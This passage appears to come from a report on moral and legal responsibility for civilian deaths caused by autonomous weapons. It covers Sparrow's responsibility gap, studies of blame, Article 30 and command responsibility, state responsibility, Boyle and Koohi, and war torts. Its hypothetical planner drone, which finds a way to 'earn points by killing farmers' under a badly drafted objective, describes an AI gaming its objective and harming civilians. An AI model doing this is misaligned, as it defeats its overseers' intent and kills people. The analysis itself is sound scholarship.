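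Programmers who warn buyers that a weapon may attack the wrong targets pass the responsibility to whoever uses it anyway. Sparrow argues that once a weapon learns from experience, blaming its programmers is like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. Holding the commander responsible instead risks punishing an officer for a decision the officer did not control.

Much of this depends on the claim that the weapon really chooses its targets. If its autonomy means only that people cannot always predict it, Sparrow thinks the commander remains responsible, like an officer who fires long-range artillery and accepts that some shells will land off target. So his argument does not excuse people who launch a drone with a known error rate. Matthias's responsibility gap covers more cases, because it requires only that the machine learns and is unpredictable. If the patrol drone's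 classifier kept learning in the field and gradually began to mistake spades for rifles, there might be a responsibility gap on Matthias's account, though there would not be one on Sparrow's.

The planner that killed the farmer does not create Sparrow's responsibility gap either, even though its act was classified as "machine choice". Sparrow's argument is about machines that can form and revise their own values, which the planner cannot do. Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, stress that the argument covers few machines, because a robot must be sophisticated enough to choose its own ends but not to feel pain. They exclude every military robot that existed at the time. A system that worked out for itself what "keep the road safe" meant would come closer to the kind of machine Sparrow describes.

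### Acceptable error

Simpson and Müller begin their reply with Sparrow's comparison to child soldiers. They see no responsibility gap in the killings by children whom the Lord's Resistance Army abducted in central Africa, because its leader, Joseph Kony, and his adult lieutenants were responsible. They argue that it is negligent to give people weapons they lack the technical and moral competence to use, and that it is also negligent to deploy a nearly autonomous weapon that is not competent to fight.

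Blaming the people in charge for negligence works well if they know, or should know, that the weapon is not competent, but less well once it has passed every test. Simpson and Müller say that it is negligent to let a learner drive alone, and that a driving test shows when someone is competent to take responsibility. A person who passes takes over that responsibility, but a drone cannot, so if it passes its tests and then kills a farmer, there may be no negligent person to blame.

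Nobody can build a bridge that could never collapse, so someone must decide how reliable it has to be. Simpson and Müller call this required reliability the tolerance level. On their account of engineering, a driver who takes a seven-ton truck over a bridge with a five-ton limit is to blame if the bridge collapses. If it collapses because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is to blame, and probably the inspector too. Nobody is to blame if it collapses in rain that comes once in 300 years and a stronger bridge would have been a waste of resources.

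For autonomous weapons, governments would set the tolerance level, engineers would build to it, and commanders would use the weapon only in the conditions that level covers. Each would be to blame for failing at their part. The tolerance level might still allow a weapon to attack, for example, one civilian for every 100 combatants, and nobody would be to blame for the resulting deaths. Simpson and Müller call this a "permissible malfunction" gap, although such deaths are not malfunctions in the sense used here.

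People who are not to blame for a harm may still owe something to its victims. Simpson and Müller give the example of a company whose malaria drug makes a few patients hallucinate. The company may be right to sell the drug and still owe those patients compensation. An army could likewise owe the farmer's family compensation and an explanation, even if the weapon's error rate was defensible. This would provide much of the respect that Sparrow demands, since the family would learn who accepted the risk and why.

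The farmer never agreed to that risk, so Simpson and Müller set two conditions for imposing it. The weapon must put civilians at less risk than an all-human army would, and the risk must be as low as technologically feasible. They compare the weapon to a dam above a valley that floods. The dam might burst, but the villagers are still better off if it makes them less likely to drown overall.

A lower death toll does not justify a policy by itself, because the distribution of risk also matters. Suppose each of 20 million people has a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so about 40 are expected to die. One policy raises the risk fivefold, to 1 in 100,000, for a million of them and nearly eliminates it for everyone else, which reduces the expected deaths to 11. Another policy eliminates the risk for half the population and halves it for the rest, which reduces the expected deaths to 10 and makes everyone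 safer. Simpson and Müller think that autonomous weapons could resemble the second policy, by taking soldiers out of danger and leaving civilians in less danger than before.

That is harder than it sounds, because the patrol drone's rate of one mistake in 2,000 is an average over all the unarmed people it classifies. If low sun on spade handles causes most of the mistakes, farmers who dig at dawn bear most of the risk. They might be safer with human guards even if the district as a whole is safer with drones. The feasibility condition also needs interpreting, because a drone that never fires is always technologically feasible.

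The Gradient's essay on punishing robots raises a different objection. Suppose an army trains a battalion so well that it endangers fewer civilians than any earlier one, and one of its soldiers then commits a war crime. The battalion's good record does not determine whether that soldier deserves punishment, so the same would hold for a weapon with comparable autonomy. This is a good objection for Sparrow's aircraft, but the essay accepts that the risk test is sufficient for current and near-future weapons, which would include the patrol drone.

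### What the commander controls and knows

Himmelreich argues that commanders have control over whether autonomous weapons do harm. On this account, a commander has control when the harm would occur if the commander gave the order and would not occur otherwise, and this holds across relevantly similar situations. The commander need not control the details, just as someone who kills at random, hoping to hit one victim, is no less responsible for hitting another.

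This account is hard to apply to rare errors. Most of the patrol drone's flights harm nobody, so the order reliably leads to harm only if "similar situations" means mornings with the same sun and the same farmer. Himmelreich leaves open how to define similar situations. The account also covers only control and sets aside what the commander must know to be responsible. An officer who launches a drone with a hidden fault controls whether it flies, but we would not normally blame the officer for the fault.

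*The Start Button Problem* (2025) adds the missing element of knowledge. It argues that commanders have control because they can choose whether to activate the weapon, and that they can foresee errors because they know it will act on its own afterwards. Being able to foresee errors doesn't seem to be enough for blame. Anyone who starts a car can foresee that it might hit someone, but we blame drivers only for taking unreasonable risks. A commander who activates a weapon knowing that something might go wrong takes a risk, and we still need something like a tolerance level to judge whether that risk was reasonable.

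In *The Soldier's Share*, Schieman starts from how armies already assign responsibility. Steven Green, an American soldier in Iraq, took part in the rape and murder of a fourteen-year-old girl and killed her parents and six-year-old sister. He had earlier told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis. Schieman thinks Green's superiors share the blame for the crimes because they left him in a position to kill, and that Green is no less to blame as a result. An autonomous weapon without moral understanding is a tool, so people share all the blame for what it does.

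Schieman argues that commanders must restrict autonomous weapons to places and times in which they can reasonably expect them to act well. For example, the US Navy's Captor, a sea mine that launched a torpedo when it detected the sound of a Soviet submarine, could not tell whether there was a war on, so commanders had to decide where and when to lay it. Sparrow complains that it is unfair to hold commanders responsible for a machine's choices, but Schieman replies, in effect, that command has always been unfair.

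The comparison with Green is less helpful when a weapon gives no warning. His superiors had plenty of evidence that he was dangerous, whereas a planner might fly safely for months before it found a way to earn points by killing farmers. Schieman expects commanders to know their weapons' limits but admits that this will become harder as weapons become more sophisticated. At some point, commanders who are told they "should have known" will not have been negligent, and will be blamed only so that someone is held responsible.

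### Accepting blame beforehand

Champagne and Tonkens propose that, before anyone deploys fully autonomous robots, a president, general or other high-ranking person sign a "blank check" accepting responsibility for whatever the robots do. The signatory would also get the credit for anything the robots did well. Champagne and Tonkens think this consent makes it fair to impose a punishment that would otherwise be scapegoating. If nobody is willing to sign, the robots are not deployed. They do not endorse using such robots, and argue only that Sparrow overlooked this way of closing the responsibility gap.

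A general who agrees to take the blame for what a robot does, does not become guilty by agreeing. A mother can pay her son's speeding fine, but paying it does not make her the one who was speeding. Champagne and Tonkens reply that blame need not follow causes, and point to ship's captains, who accept blame for their officers' actions as part of the job. But a captain also trains and supervises those officers. Similarly, a general who signs such an agreement usually has a say in whether the robots are used, and that decision may be most of the reason the general is to blame. The signature would still be useful, because a general who has to sign is more likely to ask what the planner's objective excludes.

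Chomanski (2023), in *A Moral Bind?*, discusses a similar proposal by Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard, who would allow autonomous weapons only if a person accepts responsibility beforehand for actions that nobody could foresee. They call this a moral gambit, because the person hopes that nothing goes wrong but agrees to answer for it if something does. They consider it permissible for non-lethal weapons but not for lethal ones, so it would not have justified launching the patrol drone. That seems right, because the person who accepts the gambit is risking a career but also putting the farmer's life at risk without asking him.

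Both proposals also have trouble with people who refuse responsibility. If responsibility for unforeseen harm depended on accepting it, a commander could refuse, launch the drone anyway and claim not to be responsible. Presumably we would hold that commander more responsible than one who had accepted. Acceptance can make it clear who will answer for a death, but it cannot be the only thing that makes someone answerable.

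### Punishing the machine

The Gradient's essay challenges the fourth premise and argues that some future robots could deserve punishment. Engineers would give them "machine guilt", an internal state that represents an action as wrong, registers how serious it was and causes the robot to revise how it judges such actions. The robot would feel no pain, but disabling it in a way that expressed condemnation could still deter other robots, restore trust and teach it not to repeat the offence. The essay argues that if these are good reasons to punish people, they are also good reasons to do something very similar to robots. It also questions whether the wish to make an offender suffer is respectable.

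Champagne and Tonkens object to another proposal for correcting violent robots, arguing that reprogramming may prevent the next atrocity but leaves the original act unpunished. The same seems true of machine guilt. The Gradient's essay concedes that engineers could build a robot that revised its judgements without punishment, as soon as someone told it that it had done wrong. The farmer's family would find that hard to distinguish from a software update. The patrol drone is not a candidate for machine guilt anyway, because its planner has no notion of wrongdoing to revise.

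### The farmer's death again

In the six versions of the farmer's death, the replies to Sparrow mostly assign moral responsibility to the people already identified by the tracing condition for meaningful human control. The table also lists what might excuse them.

| Version | Who is to blame | What could excuse them |
|---|---|---|
| Broken camera | Whoever cleared the drone to fly after its hard landing | A careful inspection that could not have found the fault |
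| Classifier error | Whoever accepted the error rate, if it was too high | A rate as low as the army could reasonably achieve, for dawn workers too |
| Takeover | The enemy, and anyone on the army's side who was careless with the key | Nothing for the enemy; for the army, reasonable protection of the key |
| Lost recall | Whoever approved the rule for a silent link | Good reason to think that jamming was unlikely |
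| Planner | Whoever approved the objective | Thorough review and tests that gave no sign of the danger |
| Commander | The commander | Nothing |

The label therefore affects who comes under suspicion and what they can say in their defence. The people who approved the planner's objective would struggle to excuse themselves, because any reviewer could have noticed that the specification did not protect unarmed people.

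The drone itself is not to blame in any version of the case, whatever the label. A finding of "machine choice" does not by itself excuse anyone. Nobody would be to blame if no reasonable inspection could have revealed the blurred lens, or if no reasonable test could have revealed what the planner would do. In both cases, the army would owe the family the same explanation and compensation.

Loss of control is the least useful finding for deciding who is morally responsible. In the takeover, the blame falls mainly on an enemy who deliberately targeted a farmer, while in the lost recall it may fall on an official who approved a rule months earlier. *The Guilty (Silicon) Mind* (2022) describes a harder case, in which enemy hackers make a platoon's armed robot give false threat warnings. A soldier who believes a warning and shoots a civilian has a good excuse, unless there were signs that something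 was wrong with the robot.

One person's blame also does not reduce another's, as Green's case shows. A technician's carelessness does not make the commander who knew about the farmers any less guilty.

### Whom people actually blame

Caleb Furlough, Thomas Stokes and Douglas Gillan asked 164 people to read about workplace failures by teams of humans and robots, according to Safety+Health's *Who (or what) gets blamed when robots are involved in workplace safety*. Each account emphasised the role of the worker, the robot or the surroundings, and participants assigned blame among the three. They typically blamed the worker if the worker was operating the robot. They usually blamed the robot if they read that it was autonomous and the human was only monitoring it, according to NC State, the researchers' university. ISHN, a workplace safety trade publication, reports only that participants blamed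 robots almost as much as the human.

Dawtry and Callan (2023), in *Hazardous machinery*, tested whether the label given to a machine affects how much people blame it for an accident. They gave 145 people eight short accident reports each. The reports attributed an injury to either an "autonomous robot" or a "machine" and were otherwise identical. People blamed the robots more than the machines, by 0.29 points on a seven-point scale. They also credited the robots with more agency, such as the ability to control themselves, which appeared to explain much of the difference in blame. A repeat with 143 people found a difference of 0.35 points. In the first experiment, the label made almost no difference to how much people blamed the manager responsible for safety.

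Their third experiment had a military setting. They told 282 people about an armed humanoid robot, describing it as more sophisticated to some than to others. During a raid on a terrorist's compound, in unclear circumstances, the robot fired its machine gun and killed a girl. Participants then rated how much they blamed the robot, the officer who ordered its use and the operator who deployed it.

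| Target of blame | Less sophisticated robot | More sophisticated robot |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | 2.95 | 3.53 |
| Commanding officer | 5.03 | 5.02 |
| Operator | 4.90 | 4.73 |

People blamed the more sophisticated robot more, but they did not blame the officer any less. The small drop in blame for the operator could easily be due to chance. But with 282 participants, the experiment could reliably detect only shifts of about half a point or more, so it does not rule out a modest real drop. The sophisticated robot also needed less human oversight, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of its abilities from that of its independence.

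The two sets of results may differ because the researchers asked about blame differently. Dawtry and Callan had people rate each target separately, so participants could blame the robot more without blaming anyone else less. Furlough and colleagues asked people to assign blame among three candidates, which may have encouraged them to treat blame as a fixed amount. Inquiries and newspapers often treat it that way when they look for a single cause of a death. The setting may also matter. Dawtry and Callan cite studies of self-driving cars in which autonomy reduced blame on the driver and increased it on others, such as the manufacturer. Meier, Wylie and Laham, in *Who's to Blame?*, note that there is little earlier research on cases in which a human and a machine both act autonomously.

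People can also be wrong about whether a machine is acting on its own. The Gradient's essay describes an experiment in which a robot called Robovie wrongly told people they had lost a game. The experimenters were secretly controlling it, but 71% of participants thought it was acting on its own, and 65% held it at least partly accountable. An army that described a remotely piloted drone as autonomous might benefit from the same mistake.

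People therefore do seem to blame a machine somewhat more when it is called autonomous. The evidence that they then blame the humans less is mixed, and in the one military experiment cited here, participants blamed the humans far more than the robot. But the participants in all these studies were judging other people. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, worries more about commanders, who may use the machines as a pretext for giving up their own responsibility, especially when fear of a faster enemy makes hesitation look dangerous. Surveys of the public cannot show whether commanders would do this. Champagne and Tonkens suggested asking serving officers whether they would accept responsibility in advance for autonomous robots. An officer who would launch one but not accept responsibility for it would be an example of what Filler fears.

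## What the law does with each finding

A finding of malfunction, loss of control or machine choice has different effects in a criminal trial, a claim against a state and a lawsuit against a manufacturer. A commander can be to blame for a death without having committed a crime, and a state can owe reparation even if none of its officers is to blame. Judges have had little chance to clarify these effects. Bo (2025) reported in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* that nobody had yet been prosecuted for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon.

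### Intent and knowledge

The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians. It is also a war crime to launch an attack knowing that it will cause civilian harm clearly excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. Under Article 30, the general rule on the accused's state of mind, a conviction requires both intent and knowledge. People intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. Knowledge means awareness that a circumstance exists or that a consequence will occur in the ordinary course of events.

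A person who thinks only that a death *might* occur falls outside this definition. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) interprets Article 30 as excluding recklessness and *dolus eventualis*, a similar civil-law concept that covers people who foresee a possible harm and accept the risk. It adds that the ICC kept to this strict interpretation in the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader.

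Two of the six versions of the farmer's death would give a prosecutor a strong case. In the takeover, the enemy unit meant to kill a farmer. In the other version, the commander knew who would be digging, so a death would follow in the ordinary course of events.

The broken camera and the planner are much the same to a prosecutor, though they are very different engineering problems. Neither the technician who missed the blurred lens nor the drafters who forgot to exclude unarmed people knew that the mistake would kill anyone. The planner's goal makes no difference, because the ICC can try only human beings.

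The accepted error rate is harder to judge. A single patrol drone has only about a 2% chance per day of mistaking a farm worker for a fighter, so the officer who launches it does not know that a farm worker will die. A general who sends out 50 such drones every day for a week can be more than 99.9% sure of at least one mistake. Unless the operators catch every mistake, someone will almost certainly die. The general could still reply that the drones' targets were fighters, which is a good answer to a charge of directing attacks against civilians. The charge of knowingly causing excessive harm fits better, but lawyers would argue over whether "the attack" was a single flight or the whole week.

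### The dispute over recklessness

Lawyers who want to prosecute people for taking such risks usually turn to an older treaty, the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. It makes "wilfully" attacking civilians a grave breach if the attack causes death or serious injury. The ICRC's commentary takes "wilfully" to include recklessness. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted that reading in 2003, when it convicted Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general whose troops had shelled and sniped at civilians in Sarajevo. *War Torts* (Crootof 2016) also treats either intent or recklessness as a possible basis for conviction.

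*Recklessness, Intent, and War Crimes* (2021) traces this position to the Galić judgment and examines how the tribunal used it in later cases. The position is weaker at the ICC, whose statute uses "intentionally" where the protocol uses "wilfully". Bo cites a 2008 decision in the Katanga case for the rule that war crimes of this kind require direct intent. A national court that followed the protocol might therefore convict a reckless commander whom the ICC would acquit.

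If recklessness were enough, prosecutors could charge the official who approved the rule for a silent link, provided the official foresaw jamming and knew farmers started work at dawn. They could also charge a technician who suspected the lens was damaged and cleared the drone anyway. They still could not charge the planner's drafters, because recklessness requires awareness of the risk.

Bo's earlier article, *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea* (2021), argues that a standard covering deliberate risk-taking would better reflect what is wrong with such attacks. It also concludes that most cases would not meet even this standard, because working with a partly autonomous system changes what people know and notice. An operator who sees a blurred figure labelled "rifle" may never consider that the figure could be a farmer. Lowering the standard would therefore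 expose more planners and officials to criminal liability, but not many operators.

### Failing to stop an attack

An operator might also recognise a mistake in time and do nothing. The Asser Institute's *Failures to stop autonomous weapon systems as a war crime* gives Bo's example of a weapon that is meant to attack military targets such as tanks but targets a bus full of civilians. The example raises the question of whether failing to stop the weapon is a war crime. Many legal systems treat failing to act as equivalent to acting if the person had a duty to prevent the harm.

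Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) points out that this equivalence seems to apply only to crimes defined by their results. The protocol's crime qualifies because it requires death or serious injury. The ICC's version is the act of directing the attack, whether or not anyone dies, and an operator who only watches may not have directed anything. Bo expects failures of supervision to become the main issue in such cases, as people increasingly oversee attacks instead of carrying them out.

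A genuine loss of control protects the operator from this charge, since nobody can be guilty of failing to do the impossible. But if someone gave up control in advance, a court can still examine the decision to launch.

Kevin Jon Heller, a legal scholar, thinks critics exaggerate the problem. If a normally reliable cruise missile malfunctions and kills civilians, the soldier who fired it is not a criminal unless he suspected it might malfunction. Nor is a soldier who honestly mistakes a civilian vehicle for a tank. Heller argues that any gap in criminal responsibility created by autonomous weapons is worrying only if it is larger than the existing one, and he expects these weapons to make fewer mistakes than people do.

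Bo doubts that anyone can make this comparison, because armies lack statistics on human targeting errors and because human and machine errors often cause each other. Bo also objects to accepting the existing gap, since the word "mistake" can hide failures throughout an organisation. Heller is persuasive about hidden faults, because imprisoning a soldier for one would be unjust. Bo's reply is stronger for errors that testers had already reported, as they had with the Patriot.

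Courts may also convict the wrong person. In some aviation cases that Bo discusses, investigators kept blaming pilots even as automated systems took over more of the flying. The Army board that wanted to reprimand the Patriot's tactical director seems to have made a similar choice.

### Why a weapon is not a subordinate

Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander can be guilty of crimes by forces under the commander's effective control. This applies if the commander knew about the crimes, or should have known in the circumstances, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is much easier to prove than intent. If a weapon counted as a subordinate, prosecutors could apply this standard to the officer in charge of it.

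Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) explains why command responsibility would not work for a robot's acts. A robot cannot have the mental state that a crime requires, so there is no crime for the commander to prevent or punish. The commander also cannot punish a robot, may have no warning of what it will do, and may be unable to stop it if communications fail. If a robot commits a massacre before anyone has reason to suspect it will, there may be nobody to try, whereas a court could try a human soldier who did the same.

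The legal scholars Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias defend comparing autonomous weapons to subordinates. They argue that commanders can withdraw an autonomous weapon, change its task or limit where it operates, much as they can with troops. Spadaro (2023) replies in *A Weapon is No Subordinate* that commanders can do this with any weapon, including missiles, which are not considered subordinates. The ICC's signs of effective control also include the power to promote and discipline, which commanders have over soldiers but not over equipment.

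Buchan and Tsagourias also argue that a wrongful act, without a guilty mind, should be enough to make a superior responsible. Some scholars would hold a superior responsible even if the subordinate had an excuse such as diminished mental capacity. Spadaro answers that such excuses are exceptional, whereas no machine can ever form criminal intent. Spadaro seems right about the present law, although states could create a new offence for officers who neglect a dangerous weapon.

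Article 28 still applies when both the superior and the subordinate are human. If the commander who launched the drone over the farmers committed a crime, a general who should have known and did nothing may also be guilty. A finding of machine choice rules this out unless investigators can also identify a human crime. A prosecutor therefore has little to gain from treating the weapon as a soldier who disobeyed.

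### When the state is responsible

A state can be responsible for a death even if no court could convict anyone. The main rules are in the UN's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), which largely reflect customary law but are not a treaty. A state is responsible if an act is attributable to it and violates one of its international obligations. Armed forces are organs of the state, so their official acts are attributable to it even if soldiers exceed their authority or disobey orders.

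Pacholska (2022) explains in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* that these rules on attribution require neither fault nor proof of a causal link between an officer's act and the harm. In most versions of the farmer's death, a commander launched the drone, and that is enough to connect the state to the death. In the takeover, however, the enemy unit gave the fatal order, so its state would be responsible for the killing, while the drone's owner might be responsible for protecting the key badly.

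Whether the state broke an obligation can still depend on fault. Pacholska imagines a base with an automated gun that identifies threats by their weapons and behaviour. Villagers flee towards the base at night, carrying machetes for protection, and do not respond to warnings. In one version, the commander asks human sentries to check, they confirm that the group is hostile, and the commander authorises the attack. Pacholska thinks this honest and reasonable mistake may not violate the principle of distinction if no further precautions were feasible.

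Others hold that attacking civilians violates the principle whatever the attacker believed. In support of the narrower reading, Pacholska cites a 2005 decision of the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, a 2017 English judgment and the positions of states including the United States, Israel and New Zealand. On this reading, the state escapes responsibility because of a rule about human mistakes that predates autonomous weapons.

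In Pacholska's other version, the gun fires at the villagers without anyone checking. This violates the duties of precaution and distinction, because the army did not do everything feasible to verify the target. The contrast suggests that the defence of mistake applies only when someone had a reasonable but false belief about the people under attack. A commander who sent out a drone hours earlier may have had no belief about this farmer at all. In that case, the question is whether it was lawful to launch the drone over that field.

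For more advanced machines, Pacholska proposes treating the weapon as an agent of the state, solely for the purposes of state responsibility. The state would then answer directly for a machine that acts against its instructions, as it does for a soldier who disobeys, and nobody would have to show that the commander acted wrongfully. The proposal has never been used in practice, but it would deal with machine choice without treating the machine as guilty.

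### Force majeure and foreseen faults

A state that has broken an obligation may still have an excuse. Article 23 of the General Assembly's text allows a defence of *force majeure* if an "irresistible force" or "unforeseen event" beyond the state's control made it materially impossible to meet the obligation. The defence fails if the state's own conduct caused the situation, alone or in combination with other factors, or if the state had assumed the risk.

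Pacholska notes that lawyers usually regard a simple mechanical malfunction as force majeure. That may be reasonable when a fin snaps without warning on a missile in good condition, but it is much less convincing when the army knew about the fault. Suppose an army knew about sheared pins in its guns, as South Africa's did after Lohatla, and took the guns abroad without repairing them. If another pin broke and the gun killed foreign civilians, the state could not call the failure unforeseen. It might argue that the swinging gun was an irresistible force, but its own decision to bring the gun contributed to what happened. It also could not claim that complying with the law was impossible, since the army could have left the guns at home.

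The same reasoning applies to a drone after a hard landing, or to a link that an army expects the enemy to jam. It is less clear whether setting an error rate counts as assuming the risk. The International Law Commission, which drafted the articles, says in its commentary that a state must assume a risk unequivocally and towards those to whom it owes the obligation. An error rate in a secret specification is hardly a promise to the farmer's country. It would still weaken the defence, because it is written evidence that the state foresaw such mistakes.

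*Exploring the Applicability of Force Majeure for AI Mistakes in Armed Conflict* (Albader, 2023) concludes that states should not be able to rely on force majeure as a defence for violations by autonomous weapons. That goes further than necessary for a sudden, undetectable mechanical fault, but the conclusion is sound for software, because a state that does not understand how its weapon behaves can always decide not to use it.

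### A closed gap, or one closed on paper

Pacholska argues that state responsibility leaves no special gap for autonomous weapons, because a human always decides to deploy them. Mines offer a precedent. According to Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?*, the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission awarded Ethiopia $1.5 million for deaths and injuries from landmines in the war of 1998 to 2000. It did not treat the lack of human supervision after the mines were laid as ending Eritrea's responsibility. The same should apply to a drone without a link, although a mine's owner may find it easier to predict what will set the mine off.

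Getting a state to pay is difficult. The farmer's family usually cannot bring a claim under these rules, so their government must choose to bring one. It also needs a court with authority over the other state, which generally requires that state's consent. Crootof's second *War Torts* article (2022) stresses that international law gives civilians no individual remedy for destruction in war, and that nobody is liable for unintended harm from lawful acts. A state can offer money *ex gratia*, as a favour, without admitting wrongdoing.

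In theory, state responsibility closes the accountability gap for most malfunctions and machine choices, because a state cannot escape responsibility by blaming its equipment, but it helps a family much less if they have no powerful government to press their claim.

### What a malfunction means for the maker

After a finding of malfunction, lawyers would normally look to the manufacturer. In American law, a product has a manufacturing defect if it fails to meet its design specifications, which is close to the definition of malfunction used here. It has a design defect if it poses a foreseeable and unreasonable risk that a reasonable alternative design could have reduced or avoided. The planner's missing rule about unarmed people could be a design defect, even if the software worked as written.

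Human Rights Watch doubts that victims would win a claim for either a manufacturing defect or a design defect. Courts appear not to have applied the law of manufacturing defects to software, because software is not a tangible product. A programming error that makes a drone depart from its specification might therefore count as a design defect or be covered by neither doctrine.

A defect is also harder to prove in a weapon than in an ordinary product. If a car's brakes fail, a court may infer a defect without knowing which part broke. A civilian's death does not support the same inference about a weapon, because the law of war allows some incidental deaths and the weapon may have worked as designed. To prove a design defect, the family would probably have to hire expensive experts and identify a comparable weapon with a safer design.

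In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court made such claims much harder. A Marine helicopter pilot had drowned after a crash off Virginia, and his father sued the manufacturer, arguing that the escape hatch opened outwards and would not open against the water. The Court held that a contractor is immune from design claims if three conditions hold:

- the government approved reasonably precise specifications;
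- the equipment conformed to them;
- the contractor warned the government of dangers that the contractor knew about and the government did not.

The second condition is almost the same test as the definition of malfunction. If the army approved the planner's objective and the drone followed it, *Boyle* would probably protect the company. If the drone departed from its specification, the company would have much more trouble claiming that protection. A company that won immunity by showing that the army had approved a dangerous design would, in effect, shift the blame to a customer that may also be immune.

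This protection applies only if the military does more than rubber-stamp a contractor's choices. *Military Contractors Attempt to Bar Tort Liability*, by the American law firm Kreindler, notes that *Boyle* also does not cover standard equipment bought from stock. A drone built around an ordinary commercial computer could raise both issues. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Tort Suits Against Federal Contractors*, lower courts have had to decide whether *Boyle* covers manufacturing defects and whether a separate immunity for combat extends to contractors.

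### Iran Air Flight 655

The best-known case on combat immunity began on 3 July 1988, when the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The Vincennes, an American cruiser with the computerised Aegis air defence system, was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when the Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport with both civilian and military traffic. The ship's crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter.

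American officials first said that the ship had destroyed an F-14. AeroXplorer's *Mixed Signals* recounts that the crew believed the aircraft was flying like an attacker, although Aegis had recorded it climbing. The sensors therefore seem to have worked, and the people misread the situation. The crew could have held fire, and no machine independently chose the airliner as a target. In this report's terms, the shootdown was a human mistake, with a possible design error if the system presented its information badly.

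Relatives of some of the victims sued the United States for negligence and several manufacturers for design defects in Aegis. They lost in *Koohi v. United States* (1992), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States. The court accepted that judges can hear claims about military decisions, but a federal law preserves the government's immunity for combatant activities "during time of war". The court held that "time of war" includes serious hostilities without a declaration of war.

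The court gave three reasons for the exception. Soldiers in combat should not have to worry about lawsuits, war harms so many innocent people that compensating only the victims of negligence makes little sense, and few Americans would want to punish their troops for errors made in defending themselves. The exception applies "whether the missiles we employ turn out to be 'smart' or dumb". It would have protected the government even if the crew had shot down the airliner deliberately to further a military objective.

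The judges extended the protection to the makers of Aegis, reasoning that neither the government nor its contractors owed a duty of care to people against whom the Navy directed force. They therefore dismissed the claim without deciding whether Aegis was defective. They added that the families would have had no negligence claim against the manufacturers if the crew had known the aircraft was civilian, so a deliberate human choice would also clear the maker, but for a different reason.

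The exception can also cover malfunctions. Human Rights Watch cites a suit that failed on the same ground, over a missile that struck friendly forces near the Kuwait-Saudi border. So although *Boyle* may leave a maker open to liability when a weapon departs from its specification, the exception removes much of that liability in war.

*Koohi* is more convincing about soldiers than about manufacturers. A crew under fire may have seconds to act, but engineers who design a display or set an objective have months and are in no danger. Making the engineers more careful would not make a sailor hesitate. The court answered that a lawsuit against the makers would create a duty of care that Congress meant to exclude from combat. In 2025 the Supreme Court agreed to hear *Hencely v. Fluor*, which concerns a contractor's immunity for conduct that the military had not authorised, so *Koohi* needs to be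 read alongside that case.

A foreign victim faces further obstacles because the American government is immune from many claims over policy decisions and from claims that arise abroad. The philosopher Peter Asaro told the Future of Life Institute that the army may be able to recover money from a supplier, but he sees little liability towards a person whom a weapon has wrongly targeted.

Iran also sued the United States at the International Court of Justice in 1989. The two governments settled in 1996, with $61.8 million for the families of the Iranian victims and no admission of legal liability. The families had waited almost eight years for compensation. Because of the settlement, the court never ruled on whether the United States had broken the law.

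### War torts

Crootof proposes "war torts", a body of international law that would make states pay for harm from their weapons. A tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can claim compensation. The 2016 version covers serious violations of humanitarian law and does not require proof that anyone acted intentionally or recklessly. *War Torts* compares this to the growth of modern tort law during the Industrial Revolution, when machines began to injure people in new ways.

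Under such a rule, the farmer's family would have to show that an autonomous weapon had killed him in a serious violation of the law, but not who forgot to check the lens or what the planner's drafters knew. The rule could still exclude an honest mistake if the attack was lawful on Pacholska's reading. Crootof's 2022 article extends the idea to lawful but unintended harm, whether or not an autonomous weapon caused it, which would cover that case.

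*War Torts Autonomous Weapon Systems and Liability* proposes a limited form of strict liability (liability without fault) for both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Covering both would help the family, whose compensation would not depend on proving whether a person or the software chose the target.

Human Rights Watch objects to no-fault compensation for several reasons. It argues that few governments would agree to it, and the state talks that ended in a non-binding text in September give little reason to expect otherwise. Existing schemes, such as those for vaccine injuries, support products with a clear social value, which Human Rights Watch does not think autonomous weapons have. It also argues that compensation without a finding of fault would not condemn the wrongdoers and would do little to deter them.

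A rich army might treat compensation as a fee for killing civilians. If its 50 patrol drones together caused one wrongful death a day and it paid $100,000 for each death, the annual bill would be $36.5 million. But if the army now pays nothing, that bill would still give it a reason to raise the drones' threshold for firing or keep them away from fields at dawn. Compensation need not replace a criminal trial, so prosecutors could also charge anyone who accepted those deaths and had the intent the crime requires.

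The judges in *Koohi* saw a problem with singling out some innocent victims of war for compensation. A family whose house was destroyed by an ordinary shell could fairly ask why only victims of autonomous weapons should receive money. Crootof's broader version meets this objection, but it would cost states much more, so they are less likely to agree to it. The narrower version is unfair to some victims but more likely to result in compensation for any of them.

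The table shows how each finding affects liability under existing law. War torts would mostly change the column on states, which would have to pay regardless of fault.

| Finding | Criminal liability of people | Responsibility of the state | Liability of the maker in US law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | None for a hidden fault; possible for someone who knew that civilians would die | Possible excuse for a sudden, hidden fault, but not for one the state foresaw | Normally a product claim; combat immunity largely blocks it in war |
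| Design error | Only with intent and knowledge at the ICC; other courts may accept recklessness | Likely if the army neglected feasible precautions; disputed for an honest mistake | *Boyle* blocks many claims if the government approved the design; combat immunity may block the rest |
| Loss of control | None for an operator who could not intervene; possible for whoever launched the weapon | Expected jamming is a poor excuse; after a takeover, the enemy's state answers for the killing | Depends on why control failed, with the same immunity in combat |
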